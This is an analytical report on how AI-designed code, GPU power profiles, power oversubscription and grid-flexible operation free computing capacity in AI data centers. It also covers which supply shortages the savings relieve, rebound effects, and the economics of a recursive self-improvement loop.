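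A third result was a cut of nearly 9% in the storage that software takes up. It probably comes from *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026), which used AlphaEvolve to improve compilers. A compiler can copy a short function into each place that uses it, which is called inlining. This saves the time of jumping to the function but can make the program larger. Finding the best set of functions to inline takes too long for a large program, so compilers use rules of thumb.

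In Magellan, a language model writes the logic of a new rule and leaves its numerical thresholds for a separate program to tune. Dividing the work this way cut the share of unusable candidates from over 65% to 13%. The best rule has 143 lines of code, compared with 2,115 for the existing rule in LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools. The new rule favors inlining functions that a program uses only once, since the compiler can then delete the original.

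Magellan's rule reduced the size of more than ten Google programs by an average of 8.79%. Google already had a neural network for this job, which reduced their size by 8.52%. Replacing the network with the rule would therefore shrink the programs by only about another 0.3%, although the rule is easier to maintain because it is readable code.

Speed was harder to improve. After a week of searching from scratch, Magellan couldn't beat LLVM's rule. When a newer model continued from an older model's best attempt, the result made the test program, a compiler, run 0.61% faster. Magellan's rules for deciding which values a processor should keep in its fastest storage only came close to the human-written ones.

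### Which resource each system saves

| System | Reported result | Main resource saved |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Capacity Efficiency program | Hundreds of megawatts | Processor time and the power it uses |
| ECO | Several hundred thousand normalized cores | Processor time |
| AlphaEvolve on Spanner | 20% less write amplification | Drives' writing capacity |
| AlphaEvolve on caches | No figure for efficiency | Access to slower memory or storage |
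| Magellan, for size | 8.79% smaller programs | Storage |
| Magellan, for speed | 0.61% faster test program | Processor time |

None of these results directly frees an accelerator. A megawatt saved on web servers can power AI chips only if the operator has the chips and can deliver the power to them. More efficient code can also speed up an AI job if its accelerators were waiting for an ordinary processor or a storage drive, but the published results for these systems don't measure that effect.

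Chen and colleagues tested Magellan on two problems from Google's XLA compiler. Its rules for rearranging a model's calculations scored 7% better than human-designed ones on an estimate of computational cost. On the other problem, dividing a model among TPUs, Magellan did about as well as the top entries in a public contest. Neither test measured training speed in production.

Meta has reported a larger saving on training itself. According to EconoTimes' *Meta says AI agents cut training costs for some ad models* (November 2026), agents helped engineers adapt new techniques to the company's ads models and cut the median computing needed for training to a quarter. The figure covers only selected combinations of models and techniques. The saving comes from doing less calculation per adaptation, which frees chips for other work but doesn't make them run faster.

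## Can better control of chips get more computing from a fixed power supply?

Operators can change how fast a chip runs and how much power it may draw. If a data center has no electricity to spare, any power saved on its current chips can be used to run more chips.

### Why the last bit of speed is expensive

A chip uses most of its power to switch transistors on and off. Roughly,

switching power = C × V² × f

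where C depends on how much of the chip is active, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Transistors need a higher voltage to switch faster, so near the top of a chip's range V has to rise along with f. If the two rose in proportion, power would go up with the cube of the clock speed, as it does for a fan. Lowering the clock by 5% would then cut switching power by 14%.

The saving shrinks at lower speeds because voltage can't fall below a minimum, and a chip leaks current and powers its memory for as long as a job lasts. Below a certain speed, a calculation takes so much longer that it uses more energy in total.

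An operator can set a chip's clock speed directly, or set a power limit and let the chip lower its clock speed to stay under the limit. A job that spends much of its time waiting for data from memory loses little speed when the arithmetic units slow down.

Lowering the clock alone may save less power on newer chips. Narayanaswamy, Patel and colleagues tested several of Nvidia's GPU settings in *Datacenter Energy Optimized Power Profiles* (2025). On the H100, combinations of settings cut power by 18 to 36% and performance by 3 to 16%. On the newer B200, lowering only the clock cut performance by 10% but data center power by just 5%. They attribute the small saving to the B200 already running at an efficient voltage and the rest of the server drawing the same power as before. A site that slowed its B200s this way and used the freed power to run more of them would get about 5% less computing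 in total (0.90 ÷ 0.95 = 0.947).

### Slowing the chips that would only wait

Companies often split a large model into stages, put each stage on different GPUs, and pass small batches of data through them as on an assembly line. The stages rarely take equally long. In *Reducing Energy Bloat in Large Model Training*, Chung, Gu and colleagues (2023) searched for the most even way to divide a 3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 into eight stages, and the slowest stage still took 1.25 times as long as the fastest. GPUs on the faster stages run at full power and then wait for the slower ones to finish.

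The researchers' software, Perseus, slows those GPUs so that their results arrive just in time. During the first few dozen training steps, it measures how long each piece of work takes and how much energy it uses at different clock speeds. It then maps which pieces must wait for others. The longest chain of dependent pieces determines how long a training step takes.

The algorithm begins with a slow schedule in which every piece runs at the speed that uses the least energy. It then shortens the step a little at a time, always speeding up the pieces that need the least extra energy, until the step can't get any shorter. In the final schedule, work outside the longest chain can still run slowly. Perseus also keeps the slower schedules it found along the way.

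It needs these because large jobs train many copies of a model in parallel, and every copy must finish a step before any can start the next. If one copy falls behind, perhaps because its chips are overheating, the others can slow down too:

best step time = the smaller of T′ and T*

T′ is the slow copy's step time, and T* is the step time that uses the least energy. Running slower than T* would waste energy again.

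The often-quoted saving of up to 30% from Perseus comes from an emulation. Chung and colleagues measured individual layers of two models with about 175 billion parameters each, then calculated the savings for 1,024 GPUs when one copy of the model took 20% longer than the rest. On real A100 GPUs with no slow copy, Perseus saved 3 to 13% of GPU energy and lengthened the training step by 0.1 to 2.3%. On A40s, which have a wider range of clock speeds, it saved 16 to 28.5% with almost no slowdown. These savings are relative to running every GPU at its highest clock speed. They count only GPU energy, so the percentage saved across a whole site would be smaller.

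An operator with a slow copy would usually do better to fix it than to use Perseus, because fixing it would finish the job a sixth sooner on the same chips. Perseus only reduces the energy used while the other copies wait for the slow one.

Perseus uses no machine learning. Its measurements added an average of 13 minutes to the A100 training jobs, and a conventional graph algorithm then found the schedules in about six and a half minutes.

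### Nvidia's power profiles

Perseus changes only the clock speed of the arithmetic units. A recent GPU has other settings, including its memory speed, its overall power limit and the power state of its links to other GPUs. Nvidia's engineers find good combinations for each kind of work and store them as power profiles. A user names the type of job, such as AI training, and chooses a profile for either efficiency or speed.

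Nvidia reports that the efficiency profiles save up to 15% of energy on the B200 while keeping at least 97% of performance, which allows up to 13% more throughput at a site with limited power. The basic arithmetic is

throughput at fixed power = performance per GPU ÷ power per GPU = 0.97 ÷ 0.85 = 1.14

The result is close to Nvidia's figure, but the two inputs come from different programs:

| Program | Performance lost | Power saved | Gain by the formula | Gain Nvidia reports |
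|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (language model) | 3% | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (language model) | 2% | 11% | 10% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (language model) | 2% | 9% | 8% | 6% |
| GROMACS (molecular simulation) | 1% | 15% | 16% | 13% |
| LAMMPS (molecular simulation) | 2% | 14% | 14% | 13% |

The 15% and 13% figures are for scientific simulations. The AI models in this comparison gained only 6 to 8%. Narayanaswamy and colleagues don't explain why the gains they report are lower than the formula gives. Another table in their paper lists smaller average power savings for AI. Training used 5% less power and lost 1% of performance, and inference used 8% less power and lost 3%. By the formula, those are gains of 4% for training and 5% for inference.

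The operator must buy more GPUs to get any of this extra throughput. Suppose a site has 80 MW for its servers and runs 40,000 GPUs, each using 2 kW including its share of other equipment. With DeepSeek R1's 12% power saving, each would use 1.76 kW, leaving enough power for about 5,450 more. Until the operator installs them, the site does 3% less work than before. Nvidia's *Optimize Data Center Efficiency for AI and HPC Workloads with Power Profiles* also attributes the extra throughput to adding GPUs. Whether the purchase is worthwhile depends on whether power or chips are scarcer.

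The speed profiles do give more output from the same chips by shifting power from parts that a job barely uses, such as the links between GPUs, to the arithmetic units. This raises performance by 2 to 3% with no increase in power.

These profiles don't use machine learning either. Nvidia plans to add it, first to recommend a profile based on live measurements and then to adjust the settings while a program runs.

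### Installing more than the supply could run

A cautious designer reserves enough power for every rack of servers to run at full load at the same time. The racks rarely all reach full load at once, so part of the supply goes unused. Power oversubscription means installing more equipment than the supply could run at full load.

Suppose a server hall has 10 MW and each rack can draw up to 100 kW. A cautious design that allows for every rack drawing its maximum holds 100 racks. If each rack averages 70 kW with a standard deviation of 10 kW, and their power draws vary independently, 125 racks will together average 8.75 MW and almost never exceed 9.1 MW. But the power draw of racks working on the same training run tends to rise and fall together. If all 125 reached 90 kW at once, they would need 11.25 MW.

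The operator therefore has to forecast the total load, including how often the peaks will coincide. It also needs a way to cut power quickly when the forecast is wrong. Capping each rack at 80 kW would keep the hall within 10 MW. But if the caps come on often, the extra racks will add less computing than planned.

Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* claims that its DSX Max-Q software lets a 500 MW site hold up to 30% more GPUs, which would leave each GPU with 23% less power. The efficiency profiles saved only 9 to 12% on AI models, so much of the remaining gain probably comes from using power that operators now hold in reserve. The 30% also refers to the number of GPUs rather than the work they complete, and Nvidia gives no supporting measurements from a working site.

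*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how accurate power forecasts can be. In a trial on 256 GPUs in Phoenix, Arizona, the model's typical error was 4.5% of average power. Keeping a margin of twice that error would hold back about 9% of the supply. A large site running many unrelated jobs might need less, because the errors would partly cancel out.

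### Slowing down when the grid is strained

The Phoenix team used its forecasts to reduce a cluster's power use when the grid was short of electricity. Grids are built to meet demand in the few hours each year when it is highest, so a customer that can cut back during those hours is easier to connect.

Suppose a local grid can spare 75 MW at its busiest times and 100 MW otherwise. A data center that needs constant power can have only 75 MW, while one that can cut its use by 25% for 200 hours a year can have 100 MW the rest of the time. The flexible site's supply averages 99.4 MW, about a third more, though it must also buy the chips to use the extra power. Colangelo and colleagues cite research suggesting that cuts on this scale could make room for up to 100 GW of new data centers in the US. The 200 hours are 2.3% of a year, not "far less than 1%" as they state.

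In May 2025, Emerald AI, the start-up that makes the control software Conductor, ran the Phoenix trial with Oracle, Nvidia and the utility Salt River Project. Each job had a label showing how much its average speed could fall over three to six hours: not at all, or by up to 10, 25 or 50%. Conductor could cap a job's power, pause it or give it fewer GPUs. A model predicted how each action would affect power and speed. One set of rules then slowed the most flexible jobs first, while another spread the slowdown across jobs.

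On two days, the cluster cut its power by 25% for three hours during the local demand peak. It met its power targets in all 33 experiments, and every job stayed within its allowed slowdown.

The mix of jobs made this easier. In one of the four test workloads, 20 of the 32 servers ran jobs that could lose half their speed, and six more ran jobs that could lose a quarter. In total, the cluster could give up 36% of its normal work. Before the experiments, the team had also measured how each job responded to power changes. A service that must answer users immediately would have much less room to slow down.

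A five-day trial in London in December 2025 was harder because the software didn't know in advance when jobs would start or finish. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026) report in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* that the cluster received 22 requests containing more than 200 power targets and met them all. In a replay of a 2019 grid emergency involving a lightning strike, it cut power by about 30% within 40 seconds. In other tests it cut power by 10 to 40% for two to ten hours, while the highest-priority jobs ran at nearly full speed. The cluster had 96 GPUs and drew only 130 kW, so a large data center would be a much bigger test.

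Operators can't delay users' requests for hours, but they can send some of them elsewhere. In another trial, Williams and colleagues moved 10% of a model's live requests from Virginia to Illinois during a winter peak. Moving requests relieves the grid in Virginia, but it requires spare GPUs in Illinois.

S&P Global (2026) credits a 25% power cut to DSX Flex, Nvidia's software library for connecting data centers to power-grid services (NVIDIA and Emerald AI, 2026), but doesn't name the trial. The figure matches the Phoenix result, but Colangelo and colleagues describe only Emerald's software. A later trial in Hillsboro, Oregon, used DSX Flex with Conductor. Emerald AI says the cluster cut its power by at least 25% for more than six hours on each of three consecutive days, but doesn't report how much the jobs slowed.

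### What the learned model adds

Conductor uses a model fitted to data to predict power and speed, and conventional rules to decide which jobs to slow. A simpler controller could reach a power target without predictions by reading the meter and tightening the caps until the total was low enough.

The predictions help Conductor choose where to cut power. That choice mattered in Phoenix because moderate power caps slowed pretraining more than fine-tuning or inference. The published results from Phoenix and London show that the complete system works, but they don't compare it with a simple controller that follows the same priorities, so it's unclear how much of its success depends on the learned model.

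### Which sites have connected on these terms?

A data center takes one to two years to build on average, while getting a grid connection can take up to three times as long, according to pv magazine's *On-site batteries accelerate grid access for data center developers* (2026). The article cites a Google-funded study by Camus Energy, which sells software for analyzing grids. Camus estimated that data centers could connect three to five years sooner if they both agreed to cut back at busy times and arranged their own supply capacity, such as batteries.

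In the best-documented case, most of the flexibility comes from batteries and generators. In October 2025, Portland General Electric, an Oregon utility, announced that it had found room for more than 80 MW of data center connections in 2026. Utility Dive reported that some customers would connect years earlier than expected. A start-up called GridCARE helped with the planning by using AI and hourly demand models to find spare capacity on the grid. St. John reports in *Oregon utility tries out a faster, cheaper way to power data centers* that Aligned Data Centers is building a 31 MW battery across the street from its Hillsboro site to provide some of the flexibility.

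Texas has also approved a flexible connection for an AI data center, which must cut its power use rapidly in grid emergencies (Wilden, 2026, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*). Meeting such a condition doesn't necessarily require slowing chips, since batteries or generators can also reduce what a site draws from the grid. Another Texas scheme guarantees large customers a minimum amount of power and lets them use more when the grid has capacity to spare, as one of its designers explains in Mintz's *Inside Digital Infrastructure*.

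There is still no clear public case of a utility granting a connection because software can slow a data center's chips. The closest is a pilot in Santa Clara, California. The city's utility will send signals to a multi-megawatt data center where Nvidia runs AI workloads, and Conductor and DSX Flex will adjust the data center's power use in response. The city says the results will help it plan how to supply power to growing data centers sooner. Local reporter Carolyn Schuk writes that the utility doesn't expect the software to change its long-term building plans, but sees it as a stopgap until new infrastructure is ready.

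Nvidia also plans to use the system at Aurora, a 96 MW research site in Manassas, Virginia. Measured by power, that test would be more than 700 times as large as the one in London.

The rules for connecting large customers to the grid may also change. According to Obikwelu's *The New Large-Load Compact*, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission told six regional grid operators in June 2026 to justify or reform their rules. Parker (2026) announced in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* that the three companies had formed an alliance in September to promote faster connections for flexible data centers.

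## Which shortages do the savings relieve, and how much growth in computing do they equal?

Saved electricity adds computing only if the operator has more chips to plug in, and more chips help only if there is power and money to run them. The number of chips an operator can run is roughly the smallest of three numbers:

- chips delivered
- site power ÷ (PUE × IT power per chip)
- yearly budget ÷ yearly cost per chip

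Its computing is that number multiplied by the useful work each chip does.

Suppose a site has 100 MW and each chip needs 2 kW of IT power, including its share of other equipment. At a PUE of 1.09 the site can run about 45,900 chips, and at 1.05 it can run about 47,600. But if suppliers have delivered only 40,000 chips, the lower PUE reduces the electricity bill without adding any computing. Kernels that make each chip do 10% more work add about 10% more computing whether the site is short of power or chips.

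| Saving | If power is short | If chips are short | If money is short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower PUE | Room for more chips | No help | Slightly lower electricity bill |
| Power profiles that favor efficiency | Room for more chips | Slightly less output | Lower electricity bill, but slower chips |
| Better packing and code repair on ordinary servers | Some power for other uses | No extra accelerators | Fewer servers to buy |
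| Fewer failures during training | More work per megawatt | More work per chip | More work per dollar |
| Faster kernels | More work per megawatt | More work per chip | More work per dollar |

Faster kernels may make a chip draw more electricity, because a chip that spends less time waiting for data keeps more of its circuits active. At a site that is short of power, this would offset part of the gain in speed. If new kernels made a chip 25% faster but raised its power use by 5%, computing per megawatt would rise by 19%.

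When money is short, saving chip time matters much more than saving electricity. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's data center at New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion and has about 1.1 GW of power capacity. Spread over five years, the capital cost is $7 billion a year. Electricity to run the site at full power would add about $0.67 billion a year at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 9% of the total.

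At a site with those costs, cutting PUE from 1.09 to 1.05 would save about $25 million a year, while getting 1% more work from every chip would be worth about $77 million. The PUE cut is worth far more if power is the limit, because it frees enough power to run 3.8% more chips. Buying and installing them could cost up to $1.3 billion.

### Which limit binds now?

In its November 2026 outlook, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, listed slow grid connections and shortages of advanced chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment as limits on data center growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The IEA expects the shortages to continue in the coming years and has lowered its forecast of electricity use because of them.

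Even so, it projects that the world's data centers will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies. AI-focused sites account for about 75% of the increase. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an earlier report from 2026, put electricity use at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projected 950 for 2030.

Power shortages are local. Planned data centers in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than those grids can now supply at peak, and the IEA expects that companies won't build all of them. In Virginia, the utility Dominion Energy has 70 GW of connection requests waiting, three times as much as in early 2025. S&P Global reports that getting a connection in the busiest markets now takes more than six years. New transmission lines can take three to five times as long to build as a large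 data center, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*.

An operator can build its own gas plant, but gas turbines are scarce too, and orders for them rose 70% in 2025. The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site gas supply needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the data center's demand.

Chip shortages affect everyone who buys AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) found that advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, was the tightest part of the supply chain in late 2024 and early 2025. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and the bottleneck became high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged beside the processor. The three companies that make it have sold almost everything they can produce, and large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production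 lines at one of them.

Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to continue through 2027, and the IEA's earlier report expected it to last at least that long. Advanced processor wafers may become a more serious limit after that. The four leading US chip designers used only about 11% of the world's supply of these wafers in 2024 and 2025, so they could get more by outbidding makers of phones and PCs, but newer AI chips will need a larger share.

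A lack of money hasn't yet stopped the largest companies from investing. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft made $230 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). But all except Microsoft now invest more than their operations bring in, so those four increasingly depend on lenders and investors. Smaller companies may have more trouble raising money. Asianet Newsable reports that a fund holding shares in specialist AI cloud companies had lost over 43% of its value in 2026, and a low share price makes it harder to raise money by selling new shares.

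Tom's Hardware calls power grids, not AI chips, the real bottleneck. That is probably right for a developer in Virginia, but the memory shortage is evidence that it's wrong for the world as a whole. If most new chips had no powered data center to run in, their buyers would have little reason to finance memory production. This evidence isn't conclusive, because some companies may be ordering chips long before they have power for them.

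If memory limits the world's supply of AI chips through 2027, lower PUE can't add much to total computing before 2028. It can still help an operator with chips waiting for electricity, and it can let some chips start running sooner.

An operator in that position could gain much more by replacing old chips. In an example from S&P Global, 2,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs using 4 MW replace 8,000 older Hopper GPUs using 15 MW. The new chips do nearly four times as much work per megawatt, but making them uses scarce memory.

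### Converting a gain into days

Because AI computing is growing so quickly, it helps to ask how long ordinary growth would take to provide the same increase. If computing grows by a factor G each year, it grows by G^(t/365) in t days. Setting this equal to 1 + gain gives

days of growth = 365 × ln(1 + gain) ÷ ln(G)

The result depends on which growth rate is used. Epoch AI publishes several:

| What is growing | Yearly factor | Days of growth equal to a 1% gain |
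|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Peak 8-bit capacity of all AI chips sold so far, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Largest single AI data center, since August 2024 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| OpenAI's computing power, in 2024 and 2025 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Capacity of all AI chips for running agents, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| Compute used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5 | 2.3 |

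The 2.6 figure is the best choice for the world's AI computing because it is recent and covers all chips. Growth used to be faster. Epoch AI found that the capacity sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023, and its older estimate had total capacity growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A single company can grow faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's data center power tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, and its computing power grew about fourfold a year because its chips also improved.

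The 4.6 is the growth in an index of how many requests from AI agents the chips could serve at once, and the 2.6 is the growth in the same chips' peak speed (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). In the index's standard workload, each request adds about 1,000 new tokens to a stored conversation of 262,000, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of the finding. Serving such requests takes a lot of memory, and recent chips have improved more in memory than in peak speed.

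The index measures potential. In a test with one real model, Nvidia's GB300 delivered about half of the calculated throughput. Epoch AI also expects growth in this measure to slow, because it estimates that Nvidia's next chip will be about 2.2 times better than the GB300, which was eight times better than the H200.

The table below converts some of the gains from earlier sections into equivalent growth in computing. The last three columns use the growth rates of all AI chips, OpenAI's computing and the largest training runs.

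| Gain | Extra computing | Days at 2.6 | Days at 4 | Days at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's placement rule for Borg | 0.7% | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1% less training time for Gemini | 1.0% | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 15% less PUE overhead, starting from 1.09 | 1.3% | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| PUE cut from 1.09 to 1.05 | 3.8% | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| Power profile for DeepSeek R1 | 8% | 29 | 20 | 17 |
| 20% lower serving cost at OpenAI | 25% | 85 | 59 | 51 |
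| 60% more throughput for Meta's Andromeda | 60% | 180 | 124 | 107 |

These figures assume that each gain applies to all of an operator's computing, but no gain does. The PUE and power-profile rows also assume that power limits the operator's computing and that the operator can get more chips.

The assumption matters most for the last row. If Andromeda used 1% of Meta's accelerators, the 37.5% cut in its chip time would free 0.375% of them, equal to about a day and a half of growth at a yearly factor of 2.6. If it used 10%, the saving would equal 15 days of growth. Meta hasn't published the share. If serving models took half of OpenAI's computing, the 20% saving would equal 28 days of growth at the company's own fourfold rate.

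The Borg figure needs a different correction because the Borg rule places work on ordinary processors, which are growing in number more slowly than AI chips. The growth rate for those processors is missing, but the growth in Google's data center electricity use, 38.4% in 2025, is a rough substitute. At that rate, 0.7% equals about eight days of growth.

A PUE cut also equals more days of growth in electricity use than in computing. Lowering PUE from 1.09 to 1.05 gives the servers as much extra power as 42 days of electricity growth at Google's 2025 rate. The same cut equals only 14 days of computing growth in the table, because new chips do more work per watt and computing therefore grows faster than power. Cutting PUE overhead by 15% at every data center in the world, from a size-weighted average PUE of 1.36, would save about 19 terawatt-hours a year. The world's data center electricity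 use rose 17% in 2025, and at that rate the saving equals roughly three months of growth.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its computing costs are growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A 1% saving would be worth about $100 million a quarter, or less than three days of growth in those costs.

These are all one-off gains. An operator that improves its computing by 1% stays 1% ahead of where it would have been, but its yearly growth rate doesn't change unless it keeps finding new gains.

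Epoch AI's figures for all AI chips also count the chips' peak capacity, not the work they do, so gains from faster kernels are additional to the growth it measures. But the chips that fill the space created by a lower PUE are already in its sales figures.

### Why the gains can't simply be multiplied

Multiplying the gains for Gemini, OpenAI's serving and Andromeda gives 1.01 × 1.25 × 1.6 = 2.02, which would double a company's computing. No company has achieved this, because the three gains apply to different work at different companies.

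For separate workloads, the correct calculation adds the savings, weighted by how much chip time each workload uses:

total time saved = Σ (workload's share of chip time × part of its time saved)

Suppose a company uses 40% of its accelerator time for training, 40% for serving language models and 20% for ads models. It saves 1% of the training time and 20% of the serving time, and raises throughput by 60% on a model that uses a tenth of the ads time. The total saving is 0.4% + 8% + 0.75%, or about 9% of accelerator time, which allows 10% more work on the same chips. If computing grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, this equals about 37 days of growth, compared with almost nine months for the doubling.

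Gains on the same workload can also overlap. If chips wait for data 20% of the time, a faster network might eliminate the wait, and so might a kernel that does other work in the meantime. Either change would allow 25% more work. Making both would still allow only 25% more, because the company can recover the lost time only once, so multiplying the two gains would overstate the total at 56%.

Gains can be multiplied when each improves a different factor for the same work. At a site that is short of power but can get more chips, the gains from a lower PUE and a faster kernel would multiply, provided the kernel didn't raise each chip's power use. At a site that is short of chips, only the faster kernel adds computing.

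### What happens to freed capacity?

An operator can use freed capacity for more work, or it can buy less equipment and electricity. Rebound is the extra use of a resource that follows when efficiency makes it cheaper. Economists usually express it as a share of the expected saving:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

At 0% rebound, the operator gets the full saving. At 100%, extra use cancels the saving, and above 100%, total use is higher than it would have been without the improvement. The last case is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

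How large the rebound is depends on price elasticity, the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose computing becomes k times as efficient and its price falls in the same proportion. With a constant elasticity ε,

total use after ÷ total use before = k^(ε − 1)

Total use falls if the elasticity ε is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. If efficiency doubles, total use falls by 29% when ε is 0.5 and rises by 41% when ε is 1.5.

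Faster kernels come close to meeting the condition about price, because they reduce both chip and electricity costs for each task. Cooling software saves only electricity. Electricity is 9% of costs in the New Carlisle estimate, so a 1% cut in electricity per task lowers the cost of the task by only 0.09%. Total electricity use would rise only if demand grew by more than about 11% for each 1% fall in price. That is very unlikely, so better cooling should lower electricity use wherever operators can build as much as they want.

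A data center with a fixed power supply and customers waiting will use any capacity it frees, without lowering its prices. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A company that makes its chips 10% faster at such a site can sell 10% more tokens at the old price. Its electricity use stays at the limit, so the rebound is 100%. The rebound can exceed 100% only later, if the extra revenue pays for new sites.

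### Google's 33-fold fall and 37% rise

Google reported that the electricity used for a median Gemini text prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Google's total electricity demand rose 37% in 2025, according to *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026). S&P Global cites the 33-fold fall as an example of what it calls a paradox, arguing that efficiency enables much more consumption instead of reducing it.

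The two figures are consistent with a strong rebound but don't prove one, because they measure different things. The first covers one typical text prompt, while the second covers everything the company does, including search, YouTube, cloud services for other companies and training new models. The dates also differ, since the 37% compares all of 2025 with all of 2024.

Text prompts probably use too little electricity to explain the 38.4% rise in consumption at Google's data centers. That rise came to nearly 12 terawatt-hours, based on figures in S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026). The IEA calculates that simple AI text queries would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year if they replaced every conventional internet search worldwide.

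According to the IEA, generating a video, working through a problem at length or acting as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. If a small number of these heavy tasks use most of the electricity, the energy used by a median prompt is a poor guide to the total.

Google might have grown just as quickly without the efficiency gain. Better models attract users even at the same price, and competition gives companies a reason to build data centers before they know how people will use them. Growth could also have led to the efficiency gain, because engineers have more reason to make a product efficient when many people use it. Better evidence would come from a company that cut prices for a random group of customers and measured how much more computing they bought.

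### Can efficiency still lower demand?

Total electricity use can rise and still be lower than it would have been without efficiency gains. Suppose an operator's demand would have grown from 100 MW to 150 MW, but the operator cuts the energy per task by 20%, so the same work needs only 120 MW. If lower prices bring in 10% more work, demand reaches 132 MW. The extra work cancels 40% of the expected 30 MW saving, but the operator still needs 18 MW less than it would have, more than a third of the planned 50 MW expansion.

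S&P Global reaches a similar conclusion. It describes rebound in AI as strong, but thinks efficiency could let companies avoid tens of percent of the capacity they would otherwise add. It doesn't expect this to offset growth completely. The estimate is plausible, but S&P Global doesn't give a measured elasticity to support it.

Brandt, Google's chief sustainability officer, writes that the company's 2025 carbon footprint would have been five times as large without its more efficient hardware and software and its purchases of clean energy. Part of that difference is due to the purchases rather than efficiency. Google would also probably have offered fewer AI services if its machines had cost several times as much to run per task, so the avoided emissions would be smaller than the claim implies.

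Simon Ninan, an executive at the data storage company Hitachi Vantara, told Verdict that many GPUs sit idle or do no useful work, and that better data management could cut demand for computing by 30 to 40%. His company has a commercial interest in the claim, and he gave no measurements. S&P Global estimates that typical GPU utilization is only 30 to 40% and could reach 70 or 80%, so the waste he describes is real even if he overestimates the saving.

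Whether cutting that waste reduces demand for GPUs depends on who owns them. A bank with a fixed set of models to run could do the same work on fewer GPUs and cancel its next order. An AI developer with more experiments planned than its chips can run would use the freed time immediately. If the bank cancels its order while memory is scarce, another buyer will probably take the chips, and the world's total computing capacity won't fall.

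## Can AI speed up its own progress by improving its data centers?

An AI developer that frees some of its chips can use them to train a better model, which may then find more ways to free chips. Google has completed one round of this loop. AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

Researchers call such loops recursive self-improvement, though they disagree about how much of the work AI must do before the term applies. The version that runs through data centers has four steps:

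1. Better AI finds efficiency gains.
2. The gains free compute.
3. The developer uses that compute to train better AI.
4. The better AI finds more gains.

Each step is plausible. Companies have deployed AI-written kernels that let the same chips do more work. Extra training compute has made models better for years. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve's results improved as the language model behind it got better, which supports the last step.

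Searching for savings also uses compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

### How strong the loop has to be

The loop sustains itself only if each round increases compute by at least as large a percentage as the one before, assuming the rounds take equally long. If the first round adds 10% to a company's compute and each later round adds half as large a percentage as the last, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. If every round adds 10%, compute nearly doubles after seven rounds and keeps growing. If the percentage gains get larger from round to round, growth accelerates.

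Cunningham and colleagues write the condition for acceleration as

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency > 1

They apply it to training algorithms. The first term compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. They set it to 1 because they estimate that both roughly triple each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. A model gains about 6.5 points when its training compute or algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). The loop therefore passes the threshold if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive (1 ÷ 6.5).

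Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point in a model's score actually makes engineers about 9% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic staff later said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, which is about what a 9% gain per point compounds to over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey answer is too high, but they also think the gain per point has been rising.

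In this calculation, data center savings count as extra training compute. Using the same figures, 1% more compute raises a model's score by about 0.065 points and research effort by just under 0.6%. The savings can therefore continue at the same rate only if each further 1% is no more than about 0.6% harder to find than the last.

Few people have measured how quickly such gains get harder to find. METR has started measuring this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another 1% improvement there costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. Tracking that cost over several years, for production software as well as a contest, would help show whether the condition holds.

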